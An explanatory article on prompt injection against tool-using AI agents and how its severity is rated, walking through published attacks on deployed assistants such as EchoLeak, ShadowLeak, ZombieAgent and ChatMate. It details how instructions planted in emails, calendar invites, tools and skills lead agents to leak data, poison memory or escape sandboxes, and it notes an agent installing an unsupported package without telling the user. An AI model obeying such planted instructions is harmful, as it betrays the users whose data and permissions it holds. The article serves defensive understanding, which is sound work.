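# Prompt injection that makes AI agents act on other systems, and how its severity is rated

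## What are prompt injection, tool use and severity ratings?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker puts instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them, though the software's developer never intended it to. If the software only displays the model's answer, the damage is a wrong or strange answer. Much current software also lets the model send email, open files and change records, which is called tool use, so an attacker's instruction can reach those other systems with the user's permissions. Security teams rate the severity of these flaws, mostly on scales designed for ordinary software bugs, and an injection that reaches another system generally gets a higher rating than one that only alters a reply.

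### One stream of text

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token is likely to come next. The sequence has to contain everything the model should take into account, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of any web page, email or file that the software has fetched. Developers label these parts and train models to give some priority over others. But the labels are also just text in the sequence, and nothing in the model's construction forces it to treat a fetched email only as material to read rather than as instructions to follow.

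The weakness became widely known in September 2022, when Riley Goodside asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a passage from English to French. The passage was an instruction to ignore the request and output a mocking phrase, and GPT-3 output the phrase. It did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model and that it must not follow them. The next day the programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He explained that the trick mattered in practice because companies were already building products that joined a fixed instruction to whatever a customer typed and sent the result to GPT-3 as a single string. Within days a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that worked this way, answering any post about remote work, and strangers got it to announce that it would overthrow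 the president if he did not support remote work.

Willison took the name from SQL injection, a much older attack. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. A careless program builds a command by pasting a visitor's username into the middle of it, and a visitor who enters SQL as a username can make the database run it. Programmers can prevent this by having the program send the command and the username separately, so that the database never interprets the username as a command. Willison hoped for something similar for language models, with one channel for instructions and another for data. Four days after the first post, he admitted in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he could beat SQL injection and many other attacks but had no idea how to beat this one reliably. By April 2023 he had added a note to the original post saying that separate channels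 looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with the current design of language models.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes much the same view. In December 2025 David C, one of its technical directors, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison with SQL injection had become dangerous, because it leads experienced web developers to expect a complete fix. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, whereas a language model only ever predicts the next token. He thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection in the way that programmers can prevent SQL injection. Both he and Willison argue from how present models work and offer no proof, so their conclusion might not hold for a different kind of model.

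### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Goodside's translation trick is a direct injection, in which the attacker types into the application himself to override what the developer wanted it to do. In an indirect injection, the attacker, who has no access to the application, leaves instructions in content that the application will later read on somebody else's behalf. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. A candidate hides text in a CV instructing the model to approve it for interview. The model does so, and the recruiter, who did nothing unusual, sees nothing wrong.

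Jailbreaking is trying to get a model to produce material that its makers trained it to refuse. Typically, a user describes an imaginary scenario in which the chatbot has no restrictions, then asks for the forbidden material inside that scenario. Jailbreaking doesn't require a developer's application and involves no third party's text. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. His test, quoted in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, is that an attack counts as prompt injection only if somebody has joined trusted text to untrusted text.

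The term "prompt injection" is not used consistently. The US standards institute NIST divides it into direct and indirect forms, according to Swaney (2024). OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software weaknesses, counts jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection, and so does MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The security company Pillar Security, in *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, accepts that this grouping has some logic because both attacks work through crafted input, but objects that it hides differences that matter when a team chooses its defences. The grouping also hides the fact that the victim of an indirect injection is usually a user who asked for something else, whereas a person who jailbreaks a chatbot gets what they asked for.

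The term "indirect prompt injection" comes from *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023). Until then, most people had assumed that the attacker would be the person typing the prompt. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that a model connected to a search engine or a mailbox also reads text written by strangers, and they compared processing that text to running a stranger's program. They tested the attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and on code-completion tools and test applications of their own. Bing Chat could appear as a sidebar in Microsoft's browser and read the page the user had open. Instructions on that page affected the model even when the user could not see them.

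Their paper also sorts the ways planted text can reach a model. An attacker can put it on a public web page and wait for a search to retrieve it, email it to the victim, or trick a user into copying and pasting it. He can also keep the planted text short and have it direct the model to longer instructions stored elsewhere. The possible results they list include false summaries, fraud, data theft, and messages that spread from one mailbox to the next like a computer worm. They demonstrated some of these and said that more autonomous systems would make others possible.

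### Agents and tool calls

A language model by itself only produces text. An **agent** is a language model run in a loop by software that lets it call tools and feeds the results back to it. A **tool call** is a structured request written by the model, for example to send a certain message to a certain address. The **agent software** is the ordinary program that assembles the model's input, holds the passwords or access keys, and executes the tool calls. When an agent sends an email, the model writes the request and the agent software, logged in as the user, sends the message.

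Developers began giving language models access to other software early on. Greshake and colleagues describe Toolformer, a language model trained to decide which outside service to call, when to call it and what input to send. They also mention Auto-GPT, an open-source project whose makers advertised that it could prompt itself until it finished a task. Within a few months of ChatGPT's release, Microsoft announced assistants for its office software, and ChatGPT gained plugins that connected it to other companies' services.

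David C advises developers to assume that an attacker can make the model use any tool it has access to, so the worst outcome is whatever the attacker could do with those tools directly. A model misused this way is an example of what security engineers call a **confused deputy**, a program tricked into using its legitimate permissions for someone who lacks them. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable", meaning that the risk can be reduced but not eliminated.

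An **external effect** is a disclosure or change in a system outside the conversation, such as a sent email or an altered file. **Exfiltration** means moving data to a place where the attacker can read it.

### The mailbox assistant

One case makes these definitions concrete. An office worker has an assistant with three tools. It can search and read her mailbox, search the company files that she is allowed to open, and send email from her address. The attacker is a stranger who knows her email address. He has no account at her company and no password, and he has never used the assistant. He can still send her a message, as anyone can, and so he can put text where the model will read it.

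Suppose a user asks her assistant to summarise her new mail, which includes a message from a stranger. If the message contains an instruction to describe a certain supplier as reliable and the model follows it, she reads a misleading summary, but nothing outside the conversation is affected. If the instruction is instead to search her files for contracts and email them to an outside address, the contracts leave the company, though the model's weakness is the same and the stranger's effort is about the same. Greshake and colleagues described this sort of assistant in 2023, when they listed attacks on "personal assistants that can read emails" among those that might need no human involvement.

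### Vulnerabilities, CVEs and severity ratings

Security specialists classify harm to information by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information. The office worker's company loses confidentiality when the stranger receives the contracts. Integrity means that information stays accurate and only authorised people change it, so an assistant that edits a file on the stranger's instruction damages integrity. Availability means that people can use systems and data when they need them. An injection that leaves the assistant unable to answer its user attacks availability.

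The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) give the standard definition of a vulnerability, which is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit with a negative impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability. The programme is a voluntary international effort to catalogue publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Each one receives a **CVE**, a public identifier made up of a year and a number, so that people discussing a flaw know they mean the same one. The rules advise against treating behaviour with no security impact as a vulnerability. They also forbid the organisations that assign CVEs from basing their decision only on the type of technology, such as artificial intelligence, so a flaw in an AI assistant has to meet the same definition as a flaw in a web server.

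Those organisations include software vendors, researchers, national response teams and companies that run bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. The product's vendor usually gets the first opportunity to assign the identifier. Microsoft, for instance, can assign CVEs only to vulnerabilities in its own products, as the coordination centre CERT/CC explains in *What is CVE?*.

A **severity rating** expresses how easily someone could exploit a vulnerability and how bad the result would be. Some vendors use a scale of named levels. The most common numerical method, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), combines a set of rated properties into a score from 0 to 10, with "Critical" starting at 9.0 in the current versions. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US National Vulnerability Database, describes two common uses for such scores, which are working out how severe the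 flaws on one's own systems are and helping to decide which to repair first. Deciding what to repair first has become pressing because no security team can investigate every new vulnerability. The catalogue had gained more than 67,000 CVEs in 2026 by the middle of September, and O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, reports a forecast of 96,000 for the full year.

Several parties may rate the same flaw. The vendor rates it when publishing the fix, and the researcher who found it may publish a different score. For years NIST also scored every CVE, even those that already had a score. Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) reports that a US government watchdog found this largely unnecessary, because nearly 80 percent of submissions arrived with a score and the US cybersecurity agency CISA was supplying scores as well. In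 April 2026, NIST (2026) stopped scoring CVEs that the submitting organisation has already scored, except on request, citing a 263 percent rise in submissions between 2020 and 2025. The change saves labour but removes a routine second opinion, so when the submitting organisation is the vendor, readers will more often have only the vendor's rating of its own flaw.

How much a vendor discloses can also affect the score. When a vulnerability is published without details, NIST's analysts assume the worst case, and they give a 10.0 to a flaw they know nothing about. A high score in the database can therefore result from missing information as well as from a dangerous flaw.

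### Severity and risk

Severity is a property of the flaw, while risk also depends on where the software runs and who might attack it. FIRST, the non-profit that maintains CVSS, states in its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) that the base score measures severity, not risk.

Suppose two companies use the mailbox assistant with the contract-stealing flaw. At the first, sales staff use it on mailboxes that receive messages from strangers every hour, and it can access every contract the company has signed. The second is testing it on a mailbox that accepts only internal mail, with a folder of invented documents. The flaw and its published severity are the same at both companies, but the first has an urgent problem and the second has almost none. If criminals began to use the flaw next week, the first company's risk would rise further, although the flaw itself would not have changed.

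A company can adjust a published CVSS score using optional properties that record local conditions and current threats. NIST's database supplies only the base properties, which describe the vulnerability itself, so whoever runs the software can fill in the optional ones.

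## How does an instruction hidden in an email or file become an action?

The model and the agent software exchange text several times between the arrival of the stranger's email and the theft of the contracts. Each exchange makes the input longer, and in the usual design the software sends all of it to the model again, because the model keeps no memory between outputs. A sentence that enters the input early is therefore still there when the model writes its later tool calls.

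### From the email to the tool call

The stranger sends the office worker an email that looks like a routine enquiry. It contains a passage asking any AI model that reads it to find contracts and send them to his address. He may make the passage hard for a person to see, though he doesn't have to, since she may never open the email herself. The company's mail system checks the email for forged sender details and known malware, but finds neither because the stranger wrote from his own address and sent only English sentences.

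The next morning she asks the assistant to summarise her new mail. The agent software builds the model's first input from the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool and her request. The model responds with a call to the mailbox tool for unread messages. The software checks that the tool exists and that the search terms have the right form, then sends the search to the mail server with the credential she gave the assistant during setup. The server checks that the credential is valid and covers reading mail. So far, the assistant has done only what she wanted.

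The server returns twelve messages. Eleven are ordinary mail, and one contains the stranger's passage, which reads like a request. The software adds the text of all twelve to the model's input, labelled as search results. It has a record of where the text came from, but it cannot control how much each sentence influences the model.

The software runs the model again. If the attack fails, the model writes the summary and the loop ends. If it works, the model writes another tool call, this time to search the company files for contracts. The call contains a tool name and a search term, just as it would if the user had asked for the contracts herself, and it doesn't record which part of the input led to it. The software also can't reject the call just because the user never mentioned files. People use agents to avoid spelling out every step, and an assistant summarising a customer's complaint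 might sensibly look up that customer's contract.

The file server confirms that the office worker may open these files and returns them. The software adds them to the input, which now contains her request, the stranger's instruction and the contracts he wants. On the next pass, the model writes a call to the email tool, with the stranger's address as the recipient and the contracts in the body. The software checks that the address has a valid form and that she may write to people outside the company, which she does every day. It then sends the message from her account and adds a confirmation to the input. The model writes the summary she asked for, which is the only output she sees.

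Researchers at the security company Salt Labs tested Manus, a commercial agent, on a Gmail mailbox. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, they sent an email with a hidden instruction, and Manus reported it to the user as malicious. The researchers concluded that Manus had already started to follow the instruction when a security mechanism detected that the action was dangerous and interrupted it. The user's safety therefore depended on that mechanism. The researchers later found a way past it, which the company behind Manus has since closed.

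### A confused deputy with a valid login

Every check in that sequence tested whether the office worker had permission, which she always did, and not whether she wanted the contracts sent. This makes the assistant a confused deputy, and it is also why the usual fix for confused deputies doesn't work here.

Suppose a backup program can write to any file on a company's server, and any employee can tell it where to save a copy. An employee who isn't allowed to change the payroll file names it as the destination, and the program overwrites it. A programmer can fix this by having the program check the employee's permissions first, since the request came from the employee's account. The stranger's request arrives in the text of an email instead. The model turns it into a tool call, and the software executes the call in the office worker's name, so the only permissions it can check are the office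 worker's.

David C mentions a rule, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that would restore the missing check. While a model is processing someone's information, it should have no more privileges than that person. A stranger who emails the company can't search its files, so an assistant reading his email couldn't search them either. Followed strictly, the rule would also prevent the assistant from looking up a customer's contract while reading that customer's complaint.

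In many companies, it is also hard to tell afterwards whether the agent or the employee acted. Nudge Security, which monitors the AI tools used by its customers' employees, found that some platforms give an agent its own account, but agents often run with the access of whoever set them up. An agent built by a sales manager can therefore reach whatever the manager can, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* (2026). The logs show the employee's name, and the agent's access may stay the same after that employee changes jobs within the company. Anyone investigating the mailbox theft would find a record of the office worker searching for contracts and emailing them to a stranger.

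A user's approval can also cover more than the user intended. Researchers at Glow Labs examined an outdated component that lets coding agents control a web browser. A flaw in the component allows a planted instruction to start any program on the developer's machine instead of the browser. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes how the agent software let the other program run under the developer's approval for web browsing. Nobody had seen criminals use the flaw by then, but the maintainers have abandoned the component and will not repair it.

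### Why the repair for SQL injection does not carry over

The fix for SQL injection is a parameterised query. The database receives the command with a blank where the visitor's text belongs and works out what the command does before the text goes in. It then only compares the text with the names in its table. David C points out that this works whatever the input, so the programmer doesn't have to foresee what an attacker might type.

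Nobody knows how to leave a blank of this kind in a language model's input. Labels and training only make the model less likely to follow instructions in the email. David C is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can always reword the instruction.

A database can find a customer without understanding the customer's name, but an assistant has to understand an email to summarise it. Sometimes the user also wants it to do what the email says, as when the office worker's manager sends her a list of tasks and she tells the assistant to start on them. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, writes that following instructions in content is what makes language models so useful. So even a perfect way of marking text as data would not solve the problem, because someone would still have to decide whose instructions the assistant should follow for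 which task.

Ordinary software around the model can still limit what the agent does, and David C advises developers to rely on such limits more than on keeping hostile text out. He worries that they will learn this slowly. Security researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but the attacks peaked only around 2010, when SQL was central to many websites and few were protected. Safer defaults became normal only after a decade of breaches. He fears that developers will now build language models into most applications in the same way and that a similar wave of breaches will follow.

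### Ways in

Email is the easiest way to deliver a hidden instruction because the attacker needs only an address. A calendar invitation can work in much the same way. Many calendar programs show an outsider's invitation before the user has answered it, and an agent that reads out the day's appointments will also read the description. An attacker who shares a folder with the victim's company can put the instruction in a document. If the instruction is on a web page, the attacker has to wait for an agent to visit. Willison describes a test by the security company PromptArmor in which Google's coding tool Antigravity visited a page disguised as a technical guide.

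Text from outside can also look internal by the time an agent reads it. Many companies have a web form for sales enquiries, and whatever a stranger enters there becomes a record in the company's customer database. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) describes an attack from a study by the security company Noma Security, in which an employee asked an agent to process such a record and the agent treated the stranger's text as authoritative. Limiting the agent to reading the company's own systems would not have prevented this.

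An attacker can also hide an instruction in a tool's description. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard. CYFIRMA's *Exploitation of Model Context Protocol in Agentic AI Deployments* describes its three parts: the host is the AI application, the client is a connector inside it, and the server is a small program that offers tools to the model. Each tool has a description in ordinary language, which the agent software adds to the model's input so that the model can tell when to use the tool. The publisher of a malicious server can put an instruction in that description, and the model may read it even in a session where it never calls the tool. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. Developers' own tools can be targets, and *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) examines seven widely used MCP clients for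 this vulnerability, including Claude Desktop, Cursor and Gemini CLI.

Agent skills are files of written instructions that tell an agent how to do a task, and the agent software loads them into the model's input. The model is supposed to follow a skill, so an attacker who publishes one doesn't have to disguise the instructions as something the user might have said. A malicious skill resembles an ordinary malicious program because the user chose to install it. Some skills also contain programs, which can use the permissions the agent already has. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reports that the security company Acronis found more than 575 malicious skills for OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, and that they posed as utilities and installed malware such as password stealers.

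Skills and MCP servers differ in how easily someone can change or trace them. Noma points out that a skill is usually a file that stays the same until somebody updates it by hand. An MCP server that the user has set to the latest version fetches new code whenever the agent loads it, so a harmless server can become harmful overnight. However, a security team can record exactly what an agent sends to an MCP server and what comes back. With a skill, the team can see that the agent loaded it and later deleted a file, but can only guess whether the skill caused the deletion.

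### Ways out

To steal data, the attacker also needs a way to receive it. The mailbox assistant can send an email. An agent without an email tool may be able to write somewhere the attacker can read, such as a shared document or a public discussion page. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The connector could read problem reports that anyone can file, look inside private projects, and propose code changes in a way that exposed what it found there.

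Requesting a web address also sends information, because the website's server receives the full address, which can have other text attached. If a planted instruction gets the agent to request an address on the attacker's site with part of a contract attached, the attacker can read that part in the server's records. A picture in the assistant's reply can send text the same way when the chat window loads it. Willison also counts links as a way to steal data, although they work only if the user clicks them.

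Developers can easily overlook some of these channels. In many calendar programs, accepting an invitation sends a reply to the organiser, so an agent that is allowed to accept invitations can send at least a small message to a stranger. According to Willison, almost all of the vendors in his long list of published attacks fixed the problem promptly, mostly by closing the channel through which data could leave. After such a fix, the model could presumably still follow the planted instruction, but it could no longer send the result out.

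### Willison's three conditions

In June 2025, Willison warned that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads content an attacker could have written, and can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

The mailbox assistant meets all three conditions, and so do many others. Noma found that half of the MCP servers that can communicate externally also offer access to sensitive data and take in untrusted content. Users can also create this combination themselves, for example by connecting one company's mailbox tool and another's browsing tool. Willison blames MCP for encouraging this and points out that a vendor can do nothing to protect users who mix tools this way.

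Suppose the office worker's company takes away the assistant's tool for sending email, blocks every other way for it to send data out, and gives it a tool for deleting messages and files. The assistant still reads private data and strangers' mail, but it fails the third condition because it can't send anything out. Although the stranger can't obtain the contracts, he can still get the assistant to delete them.

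Willison's warning is about theft, so he doesn't claim otherwise. His hypothetical hostile email does ask for a deletion, but only after the assistant has forwarded the user's password-reset messages, so the deletion mainly hides the theft. But an attacker needs only a way in and a tool that changes something to cause destruction, so someone who used the three conditions as a general safety test would approve an agent that can destroy a company's files. David C's advice to plan for an attacker with direct access to the tools covers this case because it doesn't depend on the kind of harm the tools can do.

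Removing a different condition leaves a different harm, as the following versions of the assistant show.

| What the assistant has | Can a stranger steal data? | What else can he do? |
|---|---|---|
| Private data, strangers' mail and an email tool | Yes | Send messages in the user's name |
| Private data, strangers' mail and a delete tool, with no outward channel | No | Delete her messages and files |
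| Strangers' mail and an email tool, with no private data | No | Send messages in her name, for instance to defraud her colleagues |
| Private data and an email tool, with no text from outsiders | No, unless he gets text in through an insider | Nothing directly |

Many MCP servers and skills can also change data or the state of a system. Noma examined hundreds of popular ones for eight kinds of risky capability and found this one most often. Attackers have tried to use this capability without stealing anything. One planted an instruction in Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, that told it to wipe users' files and cloud resources.

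### How much access people give their agents

Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that ordinary users began letting agents manage their calendars, read and write files, and control web browsers in early 2026. The reporter, who had covered cybersecurity for years and was wary at first, now has agents sort her email and fill in her expense reports.

*2026: The State of Consumer AI*, a report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, found that 36 percent of consumers have given agents access to their email, 33 percent to web browsers, 31 percent to messaging apps, 29 percent to cloud storage and 27 percent to calendars, according to a passage quoted by TechRadar. Fewer have granted access to health apps (23 percent) or financial accounts (20 percent). Menlo has an interest in agents being popular because it backs Anthropic, which it congratulates on its stock-market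 flotation at the top of *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026).

TechRadar doesn't specify who these consumers are, but the percentages are unlikely to be shares of all adults. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a survey of 7,675 people by the communications agency Channel V Media, in which only 8 percent of US adults used agentic AI. Menlo's percentages make more sense as shares of the people who already use agents, unless the term had very different meanings in the two surveys. If they are shares of agent users, about 3 percent of US adults would have given an agent access to their email, though this estimate combines two surveys that may not match. Menlo's previous edition, *2025: The State of Consumer AI* (Carolan, Martin and colleagues, 2025), used a nationally representative sample of 5,031 US adults, but that doesn't tell us which group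 the 2026 percentages describe.

Email tops Menlo's list, and a mailbox can meet all of Willison's conditions by itself. It contains private data, strangers can write to it, and an agent with permission to send email can use it to send that data out. The health apps and bank accounts that people are more reluctant to connect may be more sensitive, but strangers can't usually put text in them as easily. A user who connects only her email to an agent may therefore think she is being cautious while giving an attacker everything he needs.

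At work, employees often grant this access by clicking "allow" on an AI tool's permission request. Help Net Security reports that Nudge found at least one such connection to an Anthropic product in 74 percent of the organisations it monitors, and to an OpenAI product in 67 percent. The connections most often led to Google Workspace, Google's suite of mail and office software. These organisations are all customers of Nudge, which sells this kind of monitoring, so the figures might differ for others. The permissions last until somebody revokes them, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool. The data moves directly between cloud services without passing through the company's own network equipment.

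### How often agent components carry planted instructions

The security company Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026 for a report called *Plug and Pray*. The components came from npm and PyPI, the main public libraries of JavaScript and Python code, and from collections of MCP servers and agent skills. According to Infosecurity Magazine, prompt injection or tool poisoning appeared in 22 percent of the flagged MCP servers and 26 percent of the flagged skills.

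The 22 percent is a share of the servers Ox had already flagged as suspicious, not of the whole collection. As a made-up example, if Ox had flagged 1,000 of 20,000 servers, 22 percent of the flagged servers would be 220, or 1.1 percent of the collection.

Attackers who publish ordinary software often include code that runs as soon as somebody installs or loads it. Ox's survey found such code in 16 percent of the flagged servers and in none of the skills, but 44 percent of the skills contained instructions telling agents to send data out. That is more than the 26 percent with prompt injection or tool poisoning, so Ox evidently counted some of these instructions separately. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads research at Ox, said the approach appeals to attackers because "the agent already has the permissions it needs". A scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss a skill that contains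 only English sentences. Comparing versions would often fail too, because 82 percent of the malicious servers were already malicious in the first version Ox saw.

Island, which makes a web browser for businesses, found signs of planted instructions or manipulated output in about 3.3 percent of MCP server builds. Its count includes tricks that hide text from the user, so the share with instructions for the model is probably lower. The security company Snyk found a critical problem in 534 of the skills it examined (13.4 percent), but it counted malware and exposed passwords along with prompt injection. The antivirus company ESET scanned nearly 900,000 skills, classed about 25,000 as suspicious and blocked more than 3,000 as malicious, according to the website Live in the Future. Those are about 2.8 percent and 0.3 percent of the skills scanned.

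The results for skills differ so much partly because the companies counted different things, and none of them isolated planted instructions. All of them sell security products. For MCP servers, a few percent seems a reasonable upper guess, though it rests mainly on Island's scan. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) describes an earlier survey of 15,465 MCP servers, in which Ox found no evidence that anyone checks servers before they appear in public directories. Some of those servers had addresses on expired domains, which a stranger could register and take over.

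Counting components also leaves out how many people use each one, and a single popular server could do more harm than hundreds that nobody installs. The user may not have chosen the server. Help Net Security reports that Glow Labs looked at sessions in which coding agents had installed or suggested an outdated MCP server, and in 98 percent of them the agent had apparently taken the name from the model's training data. In one session, the agent looked up the package, received a notice that its makers no longer supported it, and installed it without telling the user.

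## What have such attacks reached in deployed assistants?

Between June 2025 and December 2026, security researchers published working attacks on assistants that Microsoft, OpenAI and Google had already released. Most read and leaked private data. A few also created a calendar event, altered the assistant's memory or ran code on the vendor's machines. All of them were demonstrations, and there is much less evidence of attacks on real victims.

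### EchoLeak and its successor

Before Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's question, it searches the company data she is allowed to see, including her email, files and Teams chats, and adds whatever seems relevant to the model's input. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider who couldn't put questions to Copilot could still get data out by sending the employee one email. They called the attack EchoLeak.

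*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the stages of the attack. The email gets past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions and stays in the mailbox. Later the employee asks Copilot about something else, such as the company's rules on leave, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. The researchers made this more likely by writing the email to match many topics. The model follows the planted instruction, picks out the most sensitive information in its input and puts it in the web address of a picture in the reply. The employee's browser then tries to load the picture. It would normally refuse to contact an unapproved website, but a Microsoft service on its approved list forwards the request, including the information, to the attacker's server.

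The employee never has to open the email. An early version of the attack required her to click a link, and another worked only if she had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. In the final version, she only had to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email. Ravia therefore says that the attack doesn't depend on any specific behaviour by the victim. However, Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, an academic case study based on Aim Labs' report, assume that the victim uses Copilot at least occasionally.

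EchoLeak could expose anything in the model's input, including the earlier conversation and whatever Copilot had fetched from the company's files and messages. What the attacker got would have depended on the conversation, so a question about a planned merger would probably have exposed more than one about holidays. The published chain breaches confidentiality but doesn't change any data, although Ravia writes that the attack completely compromised Copilot's "data integrity". According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so the researchers needed the picture.

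Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click vulnerability in a major AI application to cause concrete damage. Willison (2025), in a blog entry that borrows the title of Ravia's post, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The two views are compatible, because Ravia accepts that earlier attacks had stolen data but says that they required the user to direct the chatbot to a malicious page or severely limited what the attacker could take.

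The same research team, by then part of the network security company Cato Networks, published three more attacks on Copilot on 3 December 2026. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. A Russian news report, *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even need to open the email"; Antipov, 2026), explains how they differ. All three attacks begin like EchoLeak, with an email that Copilot retrieves while handling an ordinary request.

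The first ReLeak attack gets the data out in much the same way. The employee's browser loads a picture in Copilot's reply, and servers for Microsoft's Bing search engine pass the data on to an outside site. In June 2026, the security company Varonis published an attack that used a similar route through Bing. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) lists login codes, email, meeting details and company files among the data an attacker could steal, but that attack required the victim to click once, a step ReLeak removed.

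### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that reads sources and writes a report. Users can let it read their Gmail. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) describes an attack in which the security company's researchers sent an email containing instructions that a person wouldn't notice. The user then asked Deep Research to go through the day's mail for information about a new employee. The agent found the employee's name and address in a genuine email and added them to a URL on the researchers' server. It then requested that URL without asking the user for approval or showing any sign of what it had done.

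EchoLeak sent data out through the victim's browser, where her company had some chance of noticing. ShadowLeak's request came from OpenAI's computers and never crossed the company's network. Radware's longer account, also called *ShadowLeak*, adds that ChatGPT restricts the sites from which a reply can load pictures, but the researchers found no comparable limit on which sites the agent could contact.

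Radware demonstrated the attack only with Gmail, but argues the same method would work through any service connected to Deep Research, including Google Drive, Outlook and Teams, and could expose contracts or customer records. This seems likely, since Deep Research reads text from all of them. The agent blocked the researchers' early attempts. A simple version of the email then worked about half the time. Radware says the final version worked every time in repeated tests, but doesn't give the number of tests.

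OpenAI responded by preventing ChatGPT from adding anything to a web address before opening it. Zvika Babo, one of the researchers behind ShadowLeak, then found a way to send data out without breaking that rule, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. When the user asks ChatGPT for help with Gmail, ChatGPT reads instructions in the attacker's email and sends the attacker private data. Radware named this attack ZombieAgent and said that it could also reach Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub. In a second version, the instructions are in a file that the user has to share with ChatGPT.

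Babo also showed how the attack could spread. According to SecurityWeek, ChatGPT only leaks the addresses of people in the victim's recent mail, which helps the attacker choose his next targets, and the attacker then writes to them himself. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* compares this to a worm, which might suggest that ChatGPT emails the instructions to the victim's contacts, but if SecurityWeek is right, it sends no messages in the victim's name.

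### Attacks that write to another system

An assistant can also leak data by writing it somewhere the attacker can read. In January 2026, the security company Miggo described such an attack on Google's assistant Gemini, according to The Hacker News. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with an instruction in its description. Gemini reads the invitation only when she asks about her schedule, for instance whether she has any meetings on Tuesday. It then summarises her private meetings for a particular day and puts the summary in the description of a new event, while giving her a harmless answer.

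In many companies' calendars, the attacker could see the new event and read the summary. Where the settings hid the event from him, he would have stolen nothing, but the attack would still have damaged the integrity of the victim's calendar, because Gemini would have added a false event to it. Miggo reported the flaw before publishing it, and the attack no longer works.

ChatGPT runs code in containers, isolated environments that can't communicate directly with those of other accounts. But its containers got their software packages from the same internal OpenAI service. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* (September 2026) explains that a container could attach text to a package there and any other container could read it. Researchers at Check Point, another security company, discovered this and used the text to send instructions to the victim's agent and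 return stolen data to their own session.

To start the attack, the researchers had to get a prompt or shared conversation into the victim's ChatGPT session that told the agent to look at the stored text. While answering an ordinary question, the agent then retrieved email from the victim's connected Gmail account and sent it to the researchers. A user who had connected no other services could have lost only what they had told ChatGPT. OpenAI confirmed that it had closed this route. The researchers are the only outsiders known to have used it, although TechRadar's headline suggested otherwise.

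In the second ReLeak attack, Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document in the company's online storage. Microsoft's servers processed the document automatically, so the employee didn't have to open it. In Cato's tests, this processing sent out confidential data one to eight minutes after the conversation had ended.

These attacks wrote things mainly to get data out, but one version of ZombieAgent also changed the assistant's later behavior. ChatGPT can store information in a memory that carries over between conversations. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, a user who shared a malicious file could cause ChatGPT to store the attacker's instructions there. ChatGPT would then carry out the attacker's task before answering each new question, even in a new chat. In Radware's demonstration the task was to leak data, so sharing one file gave the attacker continuing access to the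 user's conversations. Deleting the file presumably wouldn't have helped, because the instructions were already in the memory.

### Attacks that run code

Copilot can also write and run small programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. It runs them in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to stop a program from affecting anything outside it. In 2026, researchers at Rubrik, a data security company, found a way to use a document to break out of the sandbox. They called the attack ChatMate.

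In the ChatMate attack, the victim uploads an ordinary-looking document and asks Copilot about it. Hidden instructions in the document lead Copilot to escape from the sandbox and open a two-way connection to the attacker. Lahav (2026), in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, calls this "remote prompt execution" and says that ChatMate is the first publicly documented case. The attacker can read each answer and decide what to ask next, whereas in EchoLeak he had to write his instructions in advance without knowing what Copilot would find.

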